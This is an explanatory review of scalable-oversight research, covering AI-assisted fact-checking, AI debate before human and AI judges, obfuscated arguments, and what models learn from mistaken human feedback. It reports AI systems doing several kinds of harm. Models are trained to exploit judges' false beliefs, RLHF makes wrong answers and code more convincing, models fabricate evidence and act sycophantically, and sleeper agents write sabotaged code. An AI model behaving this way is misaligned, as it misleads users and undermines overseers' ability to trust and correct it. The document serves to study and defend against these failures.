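Even when an AI's low confidence correctly flags an item for human review, assistance can lead people to the wrong answer. One item described a trading agent that bought shares after receiving insider tips and disclosed the tips in its report. All three raters who worked without help correctly judged the report not deceptive. Sonnet and Gemini both judged it deceptive, but their confidence was low enough that a selection rule would have referred the item to people. The three raters who saw candidate answers all gave the AI's wrong verdict, though with less confidence than those who judged alone.

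Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Using the AI's confidence to choose between its answer and a person's raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. On items where the AI had low confidence, showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of this improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions rather than overriding wrong ones.

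### Evidence without a verdict

A Google DeepMind team had more success with fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,918 sentences from answers written by Gemini. The team's AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave the most common verdict.

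The checker was right on 87.7% of sentences, and the majority vote of human raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right on 71.3% and the checker on 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the checker's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. Choosing by confidence worked here because the checker's confidence was fairly well calibrated and people's accuracy fell less than the checker's on the low-confidence sentences. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

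Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the checker's output. When the checker's verdict was correct, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, so their overall accuracy did not clearly improve.

Raters who saw only the search results and selected quotations gained less when the checker was right, scoring 79.3%. But when it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for raters without help, a difference that could be due to chance. This was the only form of assistance that helped when the checker was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Search results alone made no clear difference in either case.

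In another experiment, the researchers combined the checker's confident verdicts with the majority vote of raters who saw this evidence, and accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared language models with search engines as fact-checking aids for 80 online workers. They found that the workers relied too heavily on the models' explanations when these were wrong, and concluded that explanations may not be a reliable replacement for reading the passages that a search finds. Someone reading a passage has to draw her own conclusion instead of being given one along with a reason to accept it.

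The order in which people see the evidence and the AI's conclusion may also matter. Recchia and colleagues' participants could search the whole web and still became more confident in the AI's wrong answers, but they had read those answers before they started researching. Jain and colleagues' raters saw quotations without knowing the checker's verdict. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show that the order explains the results.

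Evidence shown without the AI's verdict is still not neutral, because the AI selects it. Jain and colleagues note that they classified the checker's output by its final verdict, so some quotations may have been sound even when the verdict was wrong. Their result may not hold when the search goes wrong, or when a system chooses quotations to support a false claim. Evidence also helps only evaluators who can interpret it.

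A critique helps an evaluator judge independently when she can check it herself. If it gives an input that makes a program crash, she can run the program instead of trusting the critic. If it says that the program's design is unsound and she can't judge designs, she can only accept or reject the claim without checking it. Developers who want independent judgement should therefore favour critiques that come with a test the evaluator can carry out. Such tests would also expose many invented bugs.

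The best form of help can change as evaluators gain experience. Jain and colleagues later tested a more practised group from the same pool, and accuracy without help on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the doubtful sentences, seeing the evidence no longer helped these raters, and seeing the checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate than having no help.

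Shi and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, asking for the evaluator's judgement before showing her any advice. Earlier research on decision-making suggests that this can reduce overreliance. It would also preserve her original verdict, so developers would keep any correction she dropped after seeing the advice. On items with known answers, they could count how often she abandoned a correct verdict after seeing wrong advice. They should report that figure separately from her overall improvement.

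## Debate before a judge who may be wrong

An AI critic can invent a flaw, and an evaluator who can't check the claim may believe it. Debate gives a second AI system a reason to show that the flaw isn't real. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Two systems receive the same question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, and training makes both better at winning. After training, developers can use a system's answer without running the debate.

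### How debate shrinks a question

In one of the paper's examples, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, rather than compare every possible destination.

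The proposal rests on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, because the opponent will expose anything else.

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the judge can only add numbers and test one number at a time. Alice must also say how many primes are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong, and Bob identifies a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

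The paper proves a general version of this for an idealised judge, a program that runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). Such a judge can supervise problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify, if it checks answers directly. If it instead judges debates between perfect players, it can supervise any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

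### What debate assumes about the judge

The judge has to get the last small question right. Suppose she tests every other number correctly but is sure that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13. Alice can then claim 78,499 primes, one too many, and always count the extra one in the half that contains 91. Bob can object at every split, but the debate ends at 91 and the judge sides with Alice. Asking her again would not help because she would give the same answer. Training a system to win rewards it for finding such mistaken beliefs.

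Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If Alice opens with a falsehood the judge accepts, Bob's refutation may depend on premises that both systems know to be true but the judge rejects. They argue that above some threshold of judging ability, only the systems' own capability limits what debate can achieve. Whether people are above that threshold was an open question. Possible remedies included taking majority votes, giving better judges more weight, and training judges. Judges must also accept that a debater can win by refuting one point, even if the other side has made another point they found convincing.

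In a small experiment with an image classifier as the judge, debate removed most of the judge's errors, and those that remained were largely ones a dishonest debater could produce on purpose. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six of its pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, while the honest program won 88.9% of debates in which the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance. The classifier's errors with random pixels were spread fairly widely over the digits, but the liar's successes in debates were concentrated on eights and nines, for example by passing off a 5 as an 8. The programs could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest one probably lost these debates because it couldn't point to the blank space that rules out an 8.

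### Experiments with human judges

The first experiments with people found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write a convincing argument for a correct answer and another for an incorrect one. Judges who had not read the whole text saw both arguments, but these did not help them choose correctly. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

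*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used longer debates and more skilled debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Debaters could show the judges short quotations, which the software certified as genuine, and judges could ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

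Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). They estimated that even someone who had read the story would score about 92.5%. The comparison wasn't fully controlled, because they introduced consultancy partway through the study and the participants changed over time.

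When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and responded poorly to its opponent. It was also bad at lying. Judges were right in 87% of consultancies where it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a person did.

By 2024, AI debaters were good enough to help human judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions from the same collection and had a language model generate 16 versions of each argument and submit the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. The researchers had selected these judges from a larger group because they agreed with one another and gave good explanations, so typical evaluators might do worse.

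| Experiment | Who argued | Comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People | No arguments | No improvement |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | No arguments | No improvement |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Consultancy: 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Consultancy: 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Stronger AI models | No help: 60%; consultancy: 78% | 88% |

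In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI systems were. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. A persuasive liar is less dangerous if an equally persuasive opponent can respond, at least when both can quote from a text that contains the answer.

Debates sometimes failed because of what the judge believed. Michael and colleagues examined about two dozen mistaken verdicts in debates between people and found that in 29% of them, the dishonest debater had appealed to the judge's false intuition. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. These percentages overlap because a verdict could have several causes. Better debaters could avoid leaving out important evidence, but they might also exploit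 false intuitions more often. Judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

### What hidden stories and assigned answers leave untested

Hiding the story created partial observability but not confusion, because the judges could understand any passage a debater quoted. They also had few false beliefs to overcome. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' sessions, they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

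Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with weaker language models standing in for human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, the judge did better with debate than without help, but better still when it could read the text itself. On the other tasks, where the debaters had no hidden information, debate helped little or not at all compared with letting the judge answer alone. The researchers suspected that this was partly because developers train language models to answer questions rather than judge debates, so human judges might benefit more.

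Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues' figures show how much this matters. Their judges were right in 60% of sessions with a dishonest human adviser, which implies about 88% with an honest one. If advisers were honest 90% of the time and these rates stayed the same, judges would be right about 85% of the time:

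0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.85

If the adviser were right 90% of the time, judges would score about the same with consultancy as with debate, and they would score 90% by always deferring to the adviser. Debate would still be better at catching wrong answers. If its accuracy stayed at 84% whether the AI's answer was right or wrong, judges would reject 84% of wrong answers, compared with 60% in consultancy.

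Assigning answers also differs from the original proposal, in which both systems choose what to argue and may agree. Kenton and colleagues tried letting the AI choose its answer. In consultancy, where the AI has no opponent, the judge was equally convinced whether the AI had chosen the right or the wrong answer, so training on the judge's verdicts could reinforce the AI's mistakes. When an opponent argued against the AI, the judge accepted slightly fewer correct choices and far fewer wrong ones.

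But none of these experiments let a dishonest system search through many possible falsehoods for one that its particular judge would believe. Defending an assigned wrong answer may be much harder than defending one chosen this way. Judge accuracy also doesn't directly show which strategy a system would learn. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) therefore proposes measuring how much more a system gains by telling the truth than by deceiving the judge.

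### Judges who start with a false belief

Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study became more confident in an AI's wrong answers after researching them, because of confirmation bias. An opponent who argues the other side might counteract this bias. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

The experiment covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Participants were selected so that about half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. They chose between two statements that were more specific than the general belief, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. No debater or participant had a text that was hidden from the others.

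Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028) and corrected far more mistaken beliefs than it created. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but participants became more confident.

This is the most direct evidence that debate can correct a false belief, but judges were still wrong 42% of the time after debate on questions with two options. The debate group also started below 50%, so random guessing alone would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. With only 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, chance could explain the nine-point difference between their final scores. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them. Carro and colleagues report that an earlier study of judges' prior beliefs, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*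 (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), found smaller gains among people, though its judges were more accurate to begin with.

Accuracy improved further when the researchers pooled several judges' answers and gave confident ones more weight, rising from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further. Confident verdicts were more often right. Across the single-judge and group experiments, 61.3% of individual verdicts were right after the debate, compared with 75% of those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100.

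AI judges gained less from debate. It improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance (p = 0.068). When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debate. Enlarging AI panels from three to seven judges brought no significant improvement. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but not too weak. They summarize *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) as finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

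### Training debaters against a fixed judge

All these experiments used debaters that had not trained against the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors, so the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic that argued against each solution. The judge's verdicts then stayed about as reliable as before, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate, and held up for longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

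The benefit depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped the critic from giving fuller explanations that might have helped the judge. The researchers think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions. Human judges have different weaknesses from a small language model, and nobody can be sure of finding them all in advance.

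### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate can fail even when the judge makes no mistakes. In the prime-number example, Bob knows which half of the range Alice has miscounted, but on harder problems, finding the error might take far more computation than making it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that the original theory allowed the honest side an exponential number of steps, which no real system could carry out. They designed debates that an honest system can win in a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many.

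In research at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues studied how non-experts could get correct answers from experts, as they describe in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. From this work, Barnes and Christiano identified the related problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. As *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarises it, a dishonest debater can build a long, complicated argument to which the honest debater has no short reply.

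Suppose Alice gives an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false. Neither system knows which, but Bob knows from other evidence that the conclusion is wrong. Alice challenges him to name the faulty step. If he picks one at random, there is a 99% chance that the judge will correctly find it sound. If he refuses, he seems to have no answer. The judge can't reject all long arguments, because many true conclusions need them.

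This is a particular problem for recursive debates, which break a question into smaller ones and then break those down in turn. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows that natural ways of adding recursion to the 2023 theory have this problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded with new rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the "prover", still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the "estimator", gives each one a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice can then challenge one of his estimates as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

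In the example, Bob could give each step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the whole argument then has only about a 37% chance of being sound:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Bob can therefore doubt the conclusion without knowing where the flaw is. But long chains are very sensitive to small changes in the estimates. If Bob gave each step 99.9%, the whole argument would have a 90% chance of being sound. The method's guarantee therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities must not change the conclusion. An honest prover may lose with a true claim if every argument for it is as fragile as this one. The method also depends on the judge's answers to the smallest questions, so it would not help Bob against a judge who is sure that 91 is prime.

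### Allowing for errors in unknown places

Developers might want to rely on debate when arguing that a system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines such an argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it. One of the argument's main claims is that an agent that performs well in debates is mostly honest. That doesn't follow if the agent can win by exploiting false beliefs that judges share. Carro and colleagues call this "judge hacking", and cite theoretical work by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) which shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

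Geoffrey Irving of AISI, one of the inventors of debate, proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. One AI system, Alice, tries to establish a claim, and another, Bob, challenges it. Bob may replace some of the judge's answers with his own, but he must choose a rule for which questions to overrule, and the rule can cover at most a fraction ε of them. If both systems have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if her argument would survive any set of errors within that limit.

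For example, suppose the questions are whether each number up to one million is prime, all of them count equally, and ε is 1%. Bob can then overrule the judge on 10,000 numbers.

| Alice's claim about primes below one million | True? | What Bob can do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are exactly 78,499 | No | Correct the judge's answer about 91 | Alice loses |
| There are at least 80,000 | No | Correct up to 10,000 numbers that the judge wrongly calls prime | Alice loses |
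| There are at least 60,000 | Yes | Turn 10,000 primes into non-primes, which leaves 68,498 | Alice wins |
| There are exactly 78,498 | Yes | Turn one prime into a non-prime | Alice loses |

Bob's power to overrule the judge stops Alice from winning through the judge's errors. But Bob can overrule correct answers as well as mistaken ones, so Alice can no longer prove true claims that depend on only a few of the judge's answers.

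The protection also depends on which questions are used to measure ε. Irving distinguishes between the questions people normally receive and those that trained debaters put to them. Suppose a judge errs on 1% of ordinary questions, but the debaters draw half of their questions from that 1%. She then gets at least 50 of every 100 debate questions wrong. If Bob may overrule her on only 1% of debate questions, he can correct just one of those answers. The judge who is wrong only about 91 has an error rate of one in a million on numbers in general, but Alice can lead every debate to that number.

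If developers measured Bob's allowance on ordinary questions instead, he could overrule the judge on the entire 1% that the judge gets wrong. But developers may not know the ordinary distribution of questions. They can observe what trained debaters ask, but they would then have to assume that people rarely err on those questions, even though the questions might be very unusual.

Bob's rule would also be far too large to write down, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob at the start and asking it, separately for each question, whether to overrule the judge. Developers could test the copy on a sample of questions to check that it doesn't overrule too often. But the copy would have to anticipate much of the debate, which could be very hard, and Irving does not know how to avoid this. It is also unclear how much of the guarantee would hold for debaters of limited ability.

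In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai questioned which arguments could still work under these rules. If Bob chooses his rule after seeing the main question, he can overrule the answer to every question relevant to it, because those questions are only a tiny fraction of all possible questions. Alice's exact count of the primes fails for this reason. In the version with a frozen copy, Bob sees the main question first, and Irving's reply does not address this objection.

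Dai also asked how anyone could choose a value for ε. Irving wants an assumption about people that experiments can verify, but many important questions have no known correct answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on larger teams with more expertise and time. Comparing these answers with ordinary judgements would give some indication of ε, if developers know the right distribution of questions. But the comparison would miss any false belief that the experts share with the judge.

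Irving's other suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress on a task and then lower it slightly. He conceded that this "isn't amazing", though he expects developers to need it for many safety settings. This approach would give Bob as much power to overrule the judge as the task allows, but the judge's real error rate could still be higher than ε.

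## What models learn from mistaken judgements

If the judge who is sure that 91 is prime labels training data for an AI system, the system might copy her mistake and call 91 prime. It might exploit the mistake by bringing 91 into its arguments whenever that wins approval. Or it might learn that 91 is not prime despite her labels, because her mistake conflicts with the rest of what it has learned about multiplication. Experiments have produced examples of all three outcomes.

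### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models exploit evaluators' mistakes by having people judge outputs that models produced before and after RLHF, on tasks with known answers.

In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own inputs. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, 34 on average.

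The researchers trained the models with rewards that approximated human judgement. For question answering, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) nearly as well as other evaluators' verdicts did (0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49).

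| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

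The models became barely more accurate, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. Training raised the outputs' believed value but hardly changed their true value. Evaluators weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. With only ten programmers, though, the increase in their error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

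After RLHF, the question-answering model made up more plausible evidence. Its arguments also supported the same answer throughout, whereas the earlier model's sometimes started by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators relied on their own tests instead of reading it. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program written for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3% of them, but its layout was clear enough for evaluators to find the error easily.

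As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for outputs that were actually correct. These models became more accurate, and people accepted their wrong outputs much less often than those of the models trained on imitated human judgement. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

A method that detects deliberately trained deceit may miss errors that RLHF has made convincing. Some researchers have trained models to deceive, such as "sleeper agents" that write flawed code when a certain trigger appears in the request. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, can detect a sleeper agent's flawed programs almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.3%. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own models, which nobody had asked to mislead anyone, and it did little better than guessing. One possible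 reason is that a sleeper agent must internally distinguish sabotage from ordinary work, while a model that writes a convincing but faulty program may have no internal sign that the program is faulty.

### How far the set-up explains the result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in this experiment's code, which they found while trying to build on it. During training, the software cut off the passages so early that in 86–88% of cases the model could not work out the answer from what was left. The reward models didn't see the passage at all. Because neither could check an answer against the full passage, training could do little except make the arguments more persuasive.

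When the critics reran the training with the Chatbot Arena reward and the original set-up, they also saw the reward rise while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing passages were therefore the main reason the model didn't improve, but the older model or the lack of reasoning must have contributed to the original fall in accuracy.

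Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, so they can't say whether their improved model would still have made its remaining errors more convincing. They also didn't retrain the programming model. The software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, and a limit on program length might have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but they object to treating this experiment as evidence of how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

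Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate evaluators who don't have time to check a long text, and that many developers' training software also cuts off inputs. The first point is a reasonable defence of withholding the passage from the reward model, but it doesn't justify hiding it from the model that had to answer, since the usual worry about oversight is that the system has more information than its evaluator.

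The dispute shows that what a model learns depends heavily on whether it can earn approval by being right. Accuracy improved when the model could find the answer and the reward model could check it. When neither was possible, training could only make the model more persuasive. Oversight is hardest when the system could find the answer but the evaluator can't check it. The programming experiment comes closest to that case, and the critique weakens its result the least.

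*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tested an extreme case, in which a model earned reward only for shifting a receiver's beliefs. When arguing about Old Bailey cases with a stubborn receiver, the model fabricated about one claim per game at the start of training and more than six after 100 steps. Human approval usually depends more on truth than this reward did, but the difference may be small when evaluators can't check a claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly argues that exploiting rewards makes language models indifferent to truth, which leads to empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims as well as flattery.

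### Evaluators who reward agreement

An evaluator can also teach a model to repeat other people's mistakes. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports sycophancy in all five of the AI assistants tested. Sycophancy is the tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy could fall by up to 27%.

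To see whether human feedback encouraged this, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had collected for training. They used GPT-4 to label each pair of replies on 23 features, and a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. But no single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies.

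In another experiment, crowd-workers without web access read a user's misconception and two replies. One explained why the user was wrong, and the other agreed persuasively. The workers usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no personal wish to be told they were right. Those who chose the false reply probably believed it or couldn't tell which reply was true.

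The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. For the hardest misconceptions, it preferred a reply that agreed with the misconception to a helpful correction 45% of the time. The researchers then told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 replies to each misconception, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, that reply was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% when they chose replies using an ideal reward model that always preferred the truth.

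Optimising for human preferences did not always increase sycophancy. Using Claude 2's reward model to pick replies reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy Sharma and colleagues measured, but two kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before that training, so human preferences can't be the only cause.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically why the effect can go either way. In the simplest case, every reply that agrees with a user's false claim earns g points more than every reply that corrects it. If the model agreed in a share p of its replies before training, then afterwards

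share that agrees = p × exp(kg) / (p × exp(kg) + 1 − p)

where k measures how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model. Suppose the model agrees 30% of the time at first. With k set to 1, a one-point advantage for agreement raises this to 54%, and a one-point disadvantage lowers it to 14%. Doubling k raises the 54% to 76%. But a model that agreed only 1% of the time would still do so less than 3% of the time with k at 1, because training has few agreeing replies to reinforce. A model that already knows the answer firmly is therefore better protected.

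Agreeing with a false claim can earn more reward on average than correcting it, even when evaluators usually prefer the correction. Suppose a model can agree in ten equally common ways. Evaluators prefer the correction to nine of them 60% of the time, but the tenth is so persuasive that they prefer it to the correction 99.9% of the time. Overall, they choose the correction in 54% of comparisons. But a Bradley–Terry reward model scores the nine replies about 0.4 points below the correction and the tenth about 6.9 points above it, so agreement earns 0.33 points more on average. Training then favours the tenth reply, which evaluators misjudged most often.

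Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested or insisted on a mistake. For roughly 30–40% of prompts, the models scored replies that agreed with the user higher on average than replies that corrected the mistake. Choosing the highest-reward reply from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

One proposal is to subtract a penalty from the scores of replies that agree with false claims. In the 30% example, a penalty of one point would cancel the advantage and keep the rate at 30%. But developers need a reliable way to detect agreement and need to know that the claim is false. If they share the user's false belief, they will not apply the penalty.

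*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that evaluators' preference for agreement is weaker and less uniform than this might imply. The researchers used a language model to grade how far replies in three datasets agreed with the user, and whether agreement was appropriate. The margin below is the share of all comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

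| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement was therefore for agreeing with people who were right. A model could still generalise badly from it, by learning that agreement earns reward without learning when agreement is appropriate. The large margin for invalid claims on Chatbot Arena is more worrying. Users there vote on replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that sycophancy would be worst when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, because evaluators tend to favour replies that match their own beliefs. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, since the datasets also differ in their users, topics and instructions.

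Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found causes of inappropriate agreement that don't involve human ratings. Putting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised the rate by about seven percentage points across 14 models, an effect that better evaluators would not remove.

### When a student learns more than its teacher

Models don't always learn the mistakes in their training data. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits using data with 100 randomly labelled examples added for every correctly labelled one. The networks still recognised more than 90% of new digits.

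A network can learn to recognise digits even when most of its training labels are random, because random errors don't favour any particular wrong answer. If one of every 101 images of a seven is labelled correctly and the other 100 get random labels spread evenly over the ten digits, about 11 have the label "7" and about 10 have each of the other labels. With enough data, a network can detect this small difference. Rolnick and colleagues report that networks also tolerated errors biased towards easily confused classes. But if evaluators labelled most sevens as ones, the network would learn to call them ones.

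Language models have another advantage, which is that they learn a great deal from text before anyone rates their outputs. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), a team at OpenAI, tested how much this helps in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used a weak model as a stand-in for human evaluators and trained a stronger one on its labels, mistakes included. They then compared this student with an identical model trained on correct labels:

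performance gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right on 70% of questions and the student would reach 90% if trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 84% with the teacher's labels has recovered 14 points of the 20-point gap, or 70% of it. A student that copies the teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, would score 70% and recover none of the gap.

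A student model trained on a weaker teacher's labels usually outperforms the teacher. On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap between the teacher's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Adding a term to the training objective that favoured the student's confident predictions when they differed from the teacher's raised this to nearly 80%. But students typically recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer, which is the task a reward model performs in RLHF.

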